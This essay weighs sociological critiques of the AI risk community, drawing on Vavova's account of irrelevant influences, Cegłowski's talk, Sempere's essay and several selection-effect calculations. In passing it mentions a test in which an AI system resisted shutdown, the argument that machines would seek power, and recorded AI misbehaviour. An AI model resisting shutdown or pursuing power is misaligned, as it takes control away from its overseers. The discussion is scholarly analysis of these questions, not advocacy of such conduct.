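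Sociological critiques of AI safety communities differ from one another in the same way. If a laboratory misreported a test in which an AI system resisted being switched off, the case for worrying is weaker for everyone who relied on that test. If a researcher's colleagues shun people who doubt the danger, the researcher has a reason to wonder whether fear of losing friends has affected their judgement, but a reader who has never met those colleagues does not.

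### Irrelevant influences

Fatigue and drugs are known to damage reasoning, but critics of the community mostly describe milder influences, such as living in a certain city or having certain friends. Philosophers call these irrelevant influences. White (2010) opens *You just believe that because* with his belief that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy. He believes it because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, and that memory is both a cause of the belief and a good reason for it. People who say "you just believe that because you live in Berkeley" mean that living there caused the belief but is not a reason for it.

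Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, defines an irrelevant influence as something that has affected a person's belief without bearing on whether the belief is true. Her main example comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961, largely because Europe sounded more exciting. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept a distinction in the philosophy of language that Harvard students tended to reject, although both had heard the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and it disturbed him to think that he did so, in some sense, because he had gone to Oxford.

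Irrelevant influences are so common that if they all made beliefs irrational, people would have to give up nearly everything they think. Vavova therefore looks for a way to tell the harmful ones from the harmless ones. In one of her examples, a person in an experiment reads data on pet therapy for elderly patients and finds it so convincing that they buy their grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then email to explain that half the participants had watched a video with subliminal cues, and that all of them found the data convincing. They won't say who was in which group.

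The buyer can't reasonably argue that, since pet therapy works and they believe it works, they must have been in the lucky half. An experimenter can reasonably say "How lucky that I wasn't primed!" because nobody has told them of any particular chance of having seen the cues, whereas the buyer knows the chance was 50 per cent. In Vavova's view, learning about an influence matters seriously when it makes error probable, since error is always possible.

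Her Good Independent Reason Principle holds that, to the extent that people have "good independent reason to think" they are mistaken about a claim, they must revise their confidence in it accordingly, as far as they can. "Mistaken" here covers being irrational, unreliable, overconfident or incoherent, as well as holding a false belief. "Independent" means independent of the claim and of the arguments and evidence for it, which is why the puppy buyer can't appeal to the data. The principle doesn't determine how far confidence should move, or even in which direction. A member of a community who learns that the others exaggerate the danger of AI to please their friends should become less worried, and one who learns that they play it down for fear of looking like cranks should become more worried.

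How much the origin of a belief should change an estimate depends on the case, but a simple calculation gives a rough idea. Suppose a programmer put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 per cent before moving to Berkeley and puts it at 30 per cent after a year there. The programmer comes to think there is a one in four chance that the change was due entirely to social influence rather than to the arguments. Weighting the old figure by one quarter and the new one by three quarters gives 23 per cent. Social influence would have to be very likely and very strong to bring the estimate back to 2 per cent.

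White distrusts principles that require independent support, because sceptics have long used them to cast doubt on everything. Nobody can prove that their own faculties work without relying on them. Vavova answers that the sceptic's principle tells people to revise a belief whenever they lack an independent reason to think they are right, whereas hers applies only when they have an independent reason to think they are wrong. On her principle, critics of the AI safety community have to bring evidence of error, and the community does not have to prove that it is trustworthy before its members may believe anything.

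### What would count as a good independent reason

A critic needs more than "You would think otherwise if you had different friends", and Cohen's case shows what else is needed. Setting aside their views on the analytic/synthetic distinction, Cohen thought Harvard was as good a place as Oxford for finding out philosophical truth. One of the two groups had to be wrong about the distinction, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. Vavova concludes that he should have become less confident.

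A believer in AI risk is in Cohen's position if they know of a group that is just as well placed to judge the question and mostly disagrees. Many believers would deny that such a group exists. They could say that people in the community have studied the question for years, while most computer scientists have spent very little time on it. If that is true, it is an independent reason for their denial, because it doesn't presuppose any answer to the question.

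But those same years in the community may also have harmed members' judgment. Vavova considers the possibility of a "guru effect", in which students fall under the influence of a charismatic teacher, and that it is stronger in smaller, more concentrated communities. In her example, this reassures Cohen, provided he has reason to think the Harvard students were more exposed to it. The AI safety community is small and concentrated, and a few of its writers have devoted readers, so a member who accepts her account of Cohen has some reason to ask about the effect in their own community. To judge its strength, they would need evidence about the people involved, such as whether members ever reject the leading writers' conclusions on other subjects and keep their friends afterwards.

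Critics also need evidence of the community's poor judgement that is independent of the disputed risk arguments. Someone who considers those arguments preposterous may cite the community's belief in them as a sign of poor judgement, then cite that poor judgement as a reason to dismiss the arguments. This is circular, because the critic is using a view on the disputed question to decide who is reliable about it. A record of failed predictions on other subjects would avoid this problem.

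According to Vavova, White also thinks that irrelevant influences are worrying only because they draw attention to disagreement. Vavova replies that a dictator could brainwash an entire population. Although nobody would disagree with the resulting beliefs, anyone who discovered what the dictator had done would have a reason to doubt them. If Vavova is right, unanimity within the AI safety community, or even outside it, wouldn't be enough to dismiss a well-supported charge about how the belief in AI risk spread.

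Sometimes people learn something about a belief's origin that makes them uneasy but is too weak to require them to give the belief up. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls these "gray cases" and argues that they can provide a practical reason to act on the worry. Many members of the AI safety community may be in this position, unable to tell how far their friends have influenced them. They could act on the worry by showing their reasoning to a well-informed person who doesn't share those friends.

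### The objection that good reasons should win

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that none of this should change anyone's mind. He held that a person who has good reasons for a belief can treat an upbringing that led them to it as "a piece of luck". A defender of the risk arguments might likewise accept that they found LessWrong only through a chance meeting, and be grateful for it.

Vavova answers that this position permits too much. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made them believe Portland is the capital of Maine ought to doubt it, even though what the hypnotist did has no bearing on where the capital is. On Dworkin's view, they could keep believing it as long as they thought their reasons were good. Dworkin accepted consequences like this. The philosopher Thomas Kelly defended a similar view about disagreement in 2005, but Vavova reports that he had moved away from it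 by 2010.

Kelly also raised a puzzle, which Christensen discusses. Alice examines some evidence, concludes that a claim is true and tells Ben, who has the same evidence. Alice would be wrong to count her own belief as further evidence for the claim, so it seems odd that Ben should count it. Christensen replies that Ben can use Alice's conclusion to check his own thinking. If he was inclined to reject the claim, he now has a reason to suspect that he misread the evidence. Alice can't use her conclusion to check itself, so it gives her no further support for the claim.

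A milder form of the objection is harder to answer. Kelly and several others hold that a person may give some weight to their own reasoning even when deciding whether to trust it. Suppose two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should become about equally confident in the two answers. On the milder view, the friend who calculated correctly may favour their own answer somewhat. Christensen points out that even this friend has to discount their reasoning to some degree, so the dispute is over how much. He has found no agreement. Some people tell him that the drugged puzzle-solver should be at most 20 per cent confident about Ferdinand, and others say the solver should remain certain.

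The case of AI risk is less extreme in both respects. The premises about Ferdinand guarantee the answer, whereas the risk arguments at best make their conclusion probable, so doubts about the person assessing them matter more. However, nobody has shown that living among AI safety researchers makes four people in five reason badly. It seems that evidence about friendships alone could require a moderate loss of confidence at most.

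Christensen acknowledges that even a justified loss of confidence has a drawback. The puzzle-solver whom the drug didn't affect had the right answer for the right reason and now has to doubt it. Similarly, if the risk arguments are strong, a community member who responds sensibly to good evidence of social pressure will end up less worried than the arguments warrant.

### Cegłowski's outside arguments

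Cegłowski begins his case against AI risk with eleven arguments about its substance. One is that Hawking, for all his intelligence, couldn't talk a cat into a carrier, so a brilliant machine might not be able to make people do what it wants. He then turns to his outside arguments, which he defends by asking his audience to imagine visitors in robes who make an ironclad case that a UFO is coming. Someone taking the inside view would assess that case on its merits, while someone taking the outside view would notice that the visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and conclude from experience that they are a cult.

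The reasoning in the story is sound by Vavova's standard. The compound and the chanting are independent of the argument about the UFO, and people have plenty of experience of such groups being wrong. To reach the same conclusion about AI, Cegłowski needs features of the AI safety community that are as reliably associated with error. Most of the ten outside arguments he lists don't describe such a feature.

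Several of Cegłowski's objections concern the effects of the belief on people. He says it encourages rich men to think they should take over the world before a machine can, or to see themselves as comic-book heroes. He also says it gives companies an excuse to collect more data, which improves AI, and leads people to multiply tiny probabilities by trillions of future lives, which makes poverty and malaria look unimportant. These effects don't make the danger any less likely, and none of Klement's schemes starts from the effects of a belief.

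Two other arguments concern what else believers think. Cegłowski claims that anyone who accepts the risk must also accept a "basket" of further ideas, including tiny machines that end scarcity, uploaded minds and expansion across the galaxy. He also claims that belief in powerful AI leads people to conclude that they live in a simulation. If the risk arguments required these ideas, doubts about the ideas would count directly against the risk. That would be an inside argument, and it would fail against any version of the risk arguments that doesn't need them. If the same people happen to hold all these views, the further ideas could be evidence of poor judgement, but only for someone who has a separate reason to think them false.

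Cegłowski's comparison with religion fits one of Klement's valid schemes. He argues that belief in superintelligence appeals to religious instincts, and he counts four ways in which it offers immortality. This is a rival explanation of why clever people accept the idea, so it is a fair reply to anyone who cites their cleverness as evidence. It explains the hope that a friendly machine will make everyone immortal better than the expectation that an unfriendly one will kill everyone, although Cegłowski would answer that religions have devils too. He offers a similar explanation for the claim that a machine would seek power. He compares believers to children in a tent who are frightened by their own shadows, and suggests that ambitious people imagine a machine would seek power because they would. That is a reason to distrust the claim if it merely feels obvious, but it doesn't answer the argument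 that resources and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal.

He comes closest to a charge of unreliability when he calls AI risk "string theory for computer programmers". He means that people reason from first principles through many steps about something that experiments could not test with 2016 technology. A method without feedback may preserve mistakes for years, and a critic can show that feedback is missing without first deciding whether AI is dangerous. The charge therefore meets Vavova's independence requirement. It depends on experiments being impossible, so it would weaken as researchers became able to test parts of the argument.

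Cegłowski's accusation that the field rewards craziness is potentially more serious. He says that the more outlandish someone's ideas are, the more credit other enthusiasts give them for having the courage to follow an argument to its end. Most outlandish ideas are false, so a group that promoted ideas for being outlandish would usually be wrong, and so anti-reliable by Klement's definition. But a reader who already considers extinction by machine outlandish has taken into account that most such ideas are false. If the group is equally keen on true and false outlandish ideas, its enthusiasm has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the reader's estimate. Cegłowski's only named example is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who believes he will never die and whom Google has employed for years. Kurzweil's belief that he will live for ever is hardly evidence about how people come to expect extinction.

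The talk's best argument may be the one about the listener. Cegłowski says that as a young man he listened to a radio show about conspiracies while driving home at night, and arrived convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He later found the same weakness described in Scott Alexander's essay on "epistemic learned helplessness". Alexander had read a series of eccentric histories and found each one convincing, then found each rebuttal convincing too. Because the histories contradicted one another, he decided that he couldn't trust his own sense of being persuaded. A reader who is this easily persuaded has a good independent reason to discount how persuasive the risk arguments seem, even if the people who wrote them behave well and have never met, and should discount how persuasive Cegłowski seems for the same reason.

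## The case that sociological critiques apply to both sides

Anyone who distrusts the risk arguments because of their origins can also examine the origins of that distrust. Sceptics have employers, friends, favourite writers and reputations to protect too. One reply to the critics is therefore that the sociological critiques cancel out. A more cautious reply is that they can't favour dismissing the danger, since dismissal also has social causes. Johnston comes close to the first reply when he writes that the accusation of running a paid influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

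### The alleged corporate plot

The accusation about money is the easiest to apply to both sides. Baker (2026), in *The Big Whine*, says that when Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei warn about their own products, the first question should be how they profit from the warning. He imagines a fertiliser company that announces its product could give millions of people cancer, then keeps selling it. He argues that AI executives would shut their companies down if they meant what they say. He accepts that AI might conceivably cause human extinction, but thinks Donald Trump is far more likely to do so by starting a nuclear war.

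Baker's comparison counts against the executives' sincerity or morals, but continuing to sell the fertiliser doesn't make it any safer. An executive might also keep going because they believe rivals would build the technology anyway.

Critics allege that warnings about AI risk are meant to create hype, distract from present harms or achieve regulatory capture. Alexander replies that experts outside the AI companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such plots would be "incredibly dumb".

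Alexander supports the first reply by citing a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, and two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. Yoshua Bengio took up activism in 2023, the year Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the danger. Alexander describes neither as affiliated with a major AI company, which is odd given Hinton's time at Google, though his departure suggests he wasn't protecting its share price. Others have left AI companies too, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to disparage it. His decision, like Coxon's resignation, is hard to attribute to greed, but people who resign over a danger already believe in it, so a list of them can't show how common the belief is.

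The second reply relies mostly on Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of laboratories to prevent an arms race. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win, which suggests that Brockman did not see safety talk as a way to raise money.

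This is good evidence against a plot, but it doesn't answer the other critiques. Alexander also cites a 2013 strategy discussion between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others. Amodei's presence there clears him of a commercial motive, but it also places him in the circle that critics call insular. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, raises an objection that doesn't depend on a corporate plot. He grants that the people sounding the alarm are sincere, but answers that "just because they believe it doesn't mean we should believe them", and adds that practically the entire AI safety community also belongs to the rationalist community.

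### The same charges against sceptics

Defenders of the risk arguments were examining sceptics' motives well before the current dispute. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) argued that people whose salaries, funding and shares depend on unobstructed AI development find it hard to accept that their product may be unsafe. He compared them to tobacco companies that called cigarettes harmless and oil companies that denied warming the climate. He also suggested that people may reject the idea of superintelligence because it threatens their sense of self-worth. He reported that a paper on deliberately malevolent AI drew messages from senior researchers who feared for the field's funding.

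By September 2026, Johnston reports, Amodei, Altman and Musk had all endorsed finding ways to pace the development of the most advanced AI, and more than 1,000 laboratory employees had backed the same idea in July. These endorsements count against part of Yampolskiy's account, in which history shows that people in an industry can't be relied on to support limits on it. Baker asks how warnings about AI profit the people who give them. If the profit motive can explain both reassurance and alarm, knowing that someone has it is little help in judging whether they are right.

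Yampolskiy's argument also has a circularity problem. He defines denial of AI risk as unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus, but the consensus he means is largely the AI safety community's. He calls most other AI researchers the wrong experts. When sceptics say that most AI researchers aren't worried, he answers that 2 + 2 would not be 5 even if every mathematician believed it. By the same reasoning, agreement within the AI safety community doesn't make its claims true. He also suggests warning people in advance about misinformation on superintelligence. If a community used such warnings against honest objections, it would train its members to distrust outsiders, as echo chambers do in Nguyen's account.

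More recently, Johnston used keyword searches to collect over 10,000 posts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack on AI safety advocates, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine spiked after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Many of the loudest accounts belonged to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or political groups linked to the industry, although some critics had no known industry ties. Johnston's data can't show that the accusation fits both sides equally well, because he searched only for the backlash and not for the campaign it opposed. He concedes that many of the groups warning about AI are well funded too.

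Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a group at Boston University that includes the philosopher Joshua May, argue that AI threatens the income and status of academics, writers and artists, and that many of them therefore accept weak arguments against it. They add that opposing AI has become a way to signal moral seriousness, and that people who dissent risk being attacked by their peers. They quote the psychologist Paul Bloom, who compares asking academics about ChatGPT to asking taxi drivers about Uber. The group discounts AI executives' predictions for similar reasons.

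Kumar and colleagues say that none of this refutes the critics. They also examine the arguments themselves, because a professional threatened by AI may also be an expert on what it is damaging. For example, they answer the claim that using chatbots harms the climate by calculating that a year of heavy use emits about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, compared with the average American's total of 14 tonnes a year.

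Their essay is only indirectly about extinction. The critics they have in mind say chatbots are unreliable, polluting and built on stolen work, whereas the essay itself lists human extinction among the concerns that deserve to be taken more seriously. An illustrator who resents AI companies might dismiss superintelligence as sales talk or welcome the extinction argument as one more charge against them, so we can't infer from resentment alone which view the illustrator will take.

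### How often debaters argue from motives

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked at what people on each side argue. They used language models to analyse nearly every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two models independently broke each guest's case into a conclusion and its supporting premises, and a third model settled the final version. The models sorted premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. Two doctoral students checked 200 of these chains of reasoning, and both accepted 196 without reservation.

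The analysis found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and the rest neutral. The models then paired optimists with pessimists, including guests who had never met, and identified the premises they disagreed on. Of these underlying disagreements, 40 per cent were about causal claims, 26 per cent about forecasts and only 11 per cent about values. Yann LeCun, the third of the Turing Award winners, and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, and whether well-behaved systems could stop rogue ones.

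The study also catalogues the causal chains each side proposes, some of which appeal to social or psychological causes. By a generous count, four of the 101 optimistic chains do this. Two attribute fear of AI to fiction and culture, one attributes it to the status anxiety of clever men, and one likens it to a new religion. Six of the 115 pessimistic chains mention complacency, denial or motivated reasoning. The rates are similar, about 4 and 5 per cent, but the two sides use these appeals differently. The optimists use them as a reason to discount the fear, while the pessimists argue that complacency helps cause the disaster because complacent people will fail to install safeguards. A sceptic would have to answer that claim even if people's motives were never evidence for or against their views.

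Podcast guests may be politer than people on X, and the models extracted only what guests said about AI's risks and effects, which could leave out asides about opponents. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their categories don't separate disputes about AI from disputes about what counts as good evidence. Still, if these guests are typical of serious debaters, discrediting either side's motives would leave most of that side's stated arguments unanswered.

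### Why two biases do not cancel

Suppose a worried group puts the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent, an unworried group puts it at 1 per cent, and social pressure has distorted both figures. The easiest way to model that pressure is to multiply or divide the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). The table shows what each group would have said without the pressure, under two assumptions about how strong it was.

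| Effect of pressure on the worried group | Effect of pressure on the unworried group | Worried group's corrected estimate | Unworried group's corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied its odds by 10 | Divided its odds by 2 | 4% | 2% |
| Multiplied its odds by 2 | Divided its odds by 10 | 18% | 9% |

Both rows reflect the view that everyone is biased, yet the estimates in the second are more than four times those in the first. The biases would cancel only if they were equally strong, and nobody has measured them. A reader who doesn't know which is stronger might reasonably choose an estimate in between, but should be less confident in it than if neither group were biased.

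Showing that an opponent is biased doesn't make one's own judgement more reliable. If social pressure fully explained both groups' beliefs, readers would have only the arguments and their prior views to go on. Most people start out thinking that AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction, so if the two critiques cancelled out completely, the sceptics would probably benefit more than the believers who propose the cancellation.

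The same critique can also be much stronger against one group than another. An executive who profits from alarm might issue a warning with a probability of 60 per cent if the danger were real and 50 per cent if it weren't. The warning would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which would raise a reader's estimate that the danger is real from 5 per cent to about 6. One particular employee who would lose a fortune by resigning in protest might do so with a probability of 3 per cent if the danger were real and 0.5 per cent if it weren't. That resignation would have a likelihood ratio of 6 and would raise the same reader's estimate from 5 per cent to 24. News coverage exaggerates such evidence because it reports the employee who resigned and not the thousands who stayed, some of whom might have left if they had thought the danger real.

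Insularity may be just as uneven between the two sides. Illustrators, venture capitalists and cognitive scientists have few friends or funders in common, so the same source is less likely to have misled them all. They could still share a less visible bias, such as expecting the future to resemble the past. The critique about money, though, is probably stronger against a lobbying group funded by AI investors than against an academic on either side. Koçak and colleagues found that guests from industry were less likely than others to be pessimistic about AI, across all the topics they studied. That counts against the idea that alarm is good for business, though people who fear a technology may avoid working on it.

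### The critic's own beliefs

Some critics seem to rely on a more general principle, that a belief people pick up from those around them deserves no trust. This principle counts against fear of AI catastrophe learned from other people, but also against a critic's doubt if it came from colleagues, newspapers or a favourite blogger. It is also self-defeating, because a critic who learned the principle from other people would have to give it up.

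Learning from other people isn't a defect in itself either. Kumar and colleagues say that adopting the views of respected people in one's network is natural and "probably rational", even though they think doing so has spread bad arguments about AI.

A critic can keep a critique from applying equally to their own beliefs by giving the independent evidence of error that Vavova asks for. A charge such as "they lose their jobs if they stop believing it" doesn't undermine the critic's own beliefs unless the critic would also lose their job for changing their mind. If the evidence supports the charge, defenders can't answer it by saying that everybody's beliefs have causes.

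### Applying the same test

The remaining argument is that anyone who accuses one side of a fault should look for it on the other side, using the same standard of evidence. Cremer says she lost friends and collaborators for criticising the study of existential risk, and the Boston group says that professionals who defend AI can expect a pile-on. It would be fairer to ask people who have changed their minds in each direction what they lost by doing so than to compare these two accounts.

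In his essay, Alexander clears Amodei of a commercial motive because Amodei's worries are older than his company. He also mentions, in brackets, that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried. The same test can be applied to LeCun. In 2021, years before that company existed, Yampolskiy quoted LeCun for the view that evolution gave humans a desire for power and engineers have no reason to build one into machines. LeCun's present company therefore can't be the reason he came to hold the view. But he worked for Facebook at the time, so the test doesn't rule out a commercial motive as fully as it does for Amodei, who had no job in technology in 2013.

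## Whether reading the arguments yourself removes the problem

Reading the risk arguments yourself doesn't fully remove the problem, because hardly anyone can assess them completely. If Yudkowsky is right about screening off, someone who could do so would learn almost nothing more from finding out who endorses them. But even careful readers misjudge some arguments, and they can judge only the ones that somebody has made the effort to find.

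### How much a second opinion adds

Suppose a reader is right 70 per cent of the time about whether an argument is sound, and initially thinks a new argument is as likely to be sound as not. After studying it and judging it sound, they should put the chance that it is sound at 70 per cent. A reviewer who is right 80 per cent of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of the reader's, then also judges it sound. The reviewer is four times as likely to approve a sound argument as an unsound one, so the odds rise from 7:3 to 28:3, which is a chance of about 90 per cent.

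A critic then shows that the reviewer would have approved the argument whatever its quality, because all the reviewer's friends believe the conclusion. The reader learns nothing from such an approval, so the figure goes back to 70 per cent. To bring it down to 50 per cent, the critic would also have to discredit the reader's own judgement.

| What happens after the reader judges the argument sound | Chance that it is sound |
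|---|---|
| No one else reviews it | 70% |
| An independent reviewer approves it | 90% |
| A reviewer who approves half of all arguments unread approves it | 78% |
| A reviewer who approves everything approves it | 70% |
| An independent reviewer rejects it | 37% |

Most real reviewers probably fall somewhere between the independent one and the one who approves everything. The reviewer in the third row reads only half the arguments but judges those with the usual 80 per cent accuracy, so this reviewer's approval is still some evidence that an argument is sound. As the last row shows, readers whose reviewers always agree also lose the chance to hear a useful objection.

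If the reader learned to recognise a good argument from the same friends, the critique applies to the reader too, and the 70 per cent should come down. Nobody has measured how accurately people judge arguments about AI risk, but there are signs that judging them is hard. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* included a decoy, introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, whose only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling argument. It ranked third from the bottom at making people more worried, so they may have noticed that it was irrelevant, but two of the genuine arguments ranked lower.

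Training in philosophy doesn't remove the difficulty. Sigal Samuel, a Vox writer with that training, read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Samuel found many of its arguments alarmingly compelling, then read people who think AI is a normal technology, like electricity, and found them compelling too. Samuel can usually compare an argument with its counterargument and say which is stronger, but this time could see only one view at a time, as with the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck.

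Samuel concluded that the two camps hold rival worldviews, each made of assumptions, ways of interpreting evidence, predictions and values that support one another. A faulty part is hard to spot from outside, so Samuel recommends examining each worldview's parts separately. That is good advice, because a single premise is easier to judge than a whole picture of the future. Samuel's experience also resembles Alexander's with the eccentric histories, and gives the same reason to distrust a general feeling of being convinced.

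### Arguments that someone went looking for

Suppose a community sets out to find a persuasive argument for a claim. If the claim is true, the community has a 0.9 probability of succeeding. If it is false, the probability is still 0.6, because clever people who search for long enough can make a good case for most things. The likelihood ratio is 1.5. People who searched less hard might have a 0.5 probability of succeeding if the claim were true and 0.1 if it were false, a ratio of 5. The table shows how confident a reader who starts out 50 per cent confident in the claim should be in each case.

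| Search | Likelihood ratio of a success | Chance the claim is true after a success | Chance the claim is true after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determined | 1.5 | 60% | 20% |
| Less determined | 5 | 83% | 36% |

The two searches might turn up the same argument, word for word. The ratios apply to a reader who knows only that the argument seems persuasive, which resolves the apparent conflict with Yudkowsky. A reader who could verify every step and knew all the evidence on the other side could ignore the search. Other readers need to ask how likely they would be to see an argument this persuasive if the claim were false.

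A determined search is informative mainly when it fails. A long, well-funded search for reasons to think AI is safe would therefore help someone decide whether it is dangerous, because its failure would be strong evidence of danger.

The number of attempts a community has made also matters. Nine independent searches of the less determined kind would produce at least one persuasive argument 61 per cent of the time for a false claim, and almost always for a true one. A reader who sees only a success should therefore apply a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. If the reader then learns that the other eight attempts failed, the ratio drops to about 1/22, which is strong evidence against the claim. *Against Doom and Pause AI*, by the critic segyges, endorses an essay by another critic, 1a3orn, for showing that merely having a lot of arguments is no merit. That is right if nobody knows how many arguments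 the community tried and dropped, but ten successes in twelve attempts would be impressive.

### Sempere's essay and the replies

The forecaster Nuño Sempere applied this point to AI in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023). He wrote that a small, intelligent community had spent a lot of time producing convincing arguments about advanced AI, while no community had put the same effort into finding counterarguments. He put the chance of doom at around 10 per cent, and was objecting to people who thought doom within their lifetimes was at least 70 or 80 per cent likely.

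Sempere quotes colleagues from his forecasting group, Samotsvety, who compared AI risk arguments to Christian apologetics. Far more people work full time defending Christianity than attacking it, so even a fair-minded reader of both literatures may think the defenders are winning. Marxists and libertarians can also know an answer to every objection. The colleague who drew the comparison admitted that it doesn't show who is right, since defenders of evolution once compiled similar answers to creationists.

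The imbalance can arise without dishonesty. Someone who hears the case for AI risk and thinks the chance is one in a million will work on something else rather than spend years arguing against the field. Sempere's colleagues had in mind neuroscientists who doubt that bigger networks will be enough and engineers who find progress slow. If these people had to explain themselves on the spot, their objections would probably be weak and the community would have good answers, but the same objections might be much stronger after years of work.

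Sempere also distrusts the social side of the community. He had been involved in a rationality camp for young people and thought that taking people out of their normal lives made them more receptive to strange ideas, true or not. He also noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried about AI. Both observations are higher-order evidence about the people concerned. The selection problem is harder to avoid, because it applies even to a reader who has never met any of them.

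A MIRI employee replied in the comments that people might well have spent more effort arguing against AI risk than for it, though much of that effort was the shallow kind that goes into winning an office conversation or writing a newspaper column. The employee also thought the debate was old enough for a difference in effort to matter less. Working ten times as hard helps a side a lot when people are looking for the tenth argument, but much less when they are looking for the thousandth. The employee thought selection mostly means that readers have to spend a few more minutes searching the web for the other side's case.

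Reading both sides yourself removes the problem if each has developed more than ten arguments. The employee says the opponents made a shallower effort, so they may not have, and a reader can't find arguments online that nobody has developed.

The employee added that effective altruists and rationalists look for flaws in their own arguments more than apologists do, and that incentives had not favoured pessimism. MIRI began as an organisation that wanted advanced AI as soon as possible. Its first big donor, Peter Thiel, liked its optimism and stopped giving money within a few years when he found it too gloomy. Machine-learning researchers, who greatly outnumber people working on AI risk, have strong reason to argue that their work is safe. These facts make the comparison with apologists less apt, but they concern where the arguments came from. The employee could not answer the charge of selection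 by pointing only to the arguments' merits.

Sempere answered that the employee's own job was in research communications, and that no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" was paying anyone to say that MIRI was wrong. The employee linked to a list of reasons for optimism they had published in 2018. Another commenter thought one post counted for little compared with everything MIRI had written about the danger.

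The employee called this a trap. If people who think the danger is high publish mostly arguments for it, readers suspect them of hiding the others. If they publish equal numbers on both sides, readers conclude that they can't think the danger is high. The employee is right that a raw count of arguments shows very little, because believers would mostly publish arguments for their belief whether or not it was true. Sempere replied that he was not accusing anyone of hiding anything, and that nobody needed a conspiracy to explain why there are so many medieval proofs of God. He said experiments, mathematical proofs and very compelling arguments would still move him, but fuzzy arguments would move him much less.

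He also expected his own essay to suffer from the imbalance, because he had spent a few days on it and the community could easily spend several weeks rebutting it.

### Why those who know the arguments best tend to believe them

Defenders often observe that people who have studied the risk arguments closely tend to accept them. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes at length an explanation from the economist Philip Trammell that doesn't require the arguments to be good. In Trammell's model, how compelling an argument seems to someone is its true strength plus a random error. People who find the first round of arguments unconvincing lose interest and leave, so only those who found it convincing stay for the second.

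Suppose the case for a claim has five steps, four in five of the people who hear each step accept it, and those who reject a step leave. Out of 1,000 people who start, 410 hear the last step and 328 accept it, so 80 per cent of those who heard the whole case believe the claim. But if all 1,000 had stayed, and each step had been as convincing to those who left as to those who remained, about two thirds would have rejected at least one step. Believers can also truthfully tell each person who left that most people who considered the step that person rejected had accepted it.

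Noosphere89 reports a suggestion from 1a3orn about how this problem could get worse. Some fraudsters send e-mails that most people find absurd, so that only the gullible reply. Even if nobody intended it, a movement with an off-putting early stage would likewise face fewer objections later, and a rude leader would have the same effect by discouraging critics from reading on.

One reader of Trammell's original post objected that if a false claim has enough arguments, everyone who keeps reading should eventually reach the weak ones and drop out, so the people who know the most might have the most accurate opinions. That depends on whether they keep judging each argument afresh. People who have already accepted four arguments, and made friends with others who have, may judge the fifth less critically.

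Another commenter, Raemon, described holding back for some time because clever people could probably have made a convincing case even if the claim were false. Raemon's mind changed over four years of reading the critics, including Robin Hanson, who did not seem to understand the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad replies are some evidence for a claim, but thought selection limits how much anyone can learn from them. If most able sceptics leave early, the replies will be poor whether or not the claim is true.

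### Whether anyone can test the arguments

A successful prediction would help with both problems, since it would support an argument however persuasive readers found the argument and however hard someone had searched for it. Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize and have heard from critics that their work will destroy the world, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer none. The chapter of the book that explains why AI systems would acquire dangerous goals includes an 800-word conversation between two imaginary aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company, but almost no research. Barnett and his colleagues want the theory to make falsifiable predictions about earlier systems, and don't ask for a hostile superintelligence as proof.

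Yudkowsky and Soares think a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because its makers trained it to act friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be generous or might be plotting to poison the office, but nobody should take the second explanation seriously without specific evidence of a plot. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because we think the plot unlikely based on long experience with coworkers, which we don't have with machines more capable than people.

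Barnett and his co-authors call the theory unfalsifiable, yet they also say it would most naturally predict that people would often catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which rarely happens. These claims are in some tension, because a theory that predicts this is falsifiable. The remaining charge is that Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpret the theory whenever they face awkward evidence, which is a claim about how two people reason.

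The book's online appendix also lists six kinds of recorded misbehaviour by AI systems as support for the theory. If misbehaviour makes the theory more likely, good behaviour has to make it less likely, though perhaps only slightly. Yudkowsky and Soares can't count misbehaviour as evidence while giving good behaviour no weight.

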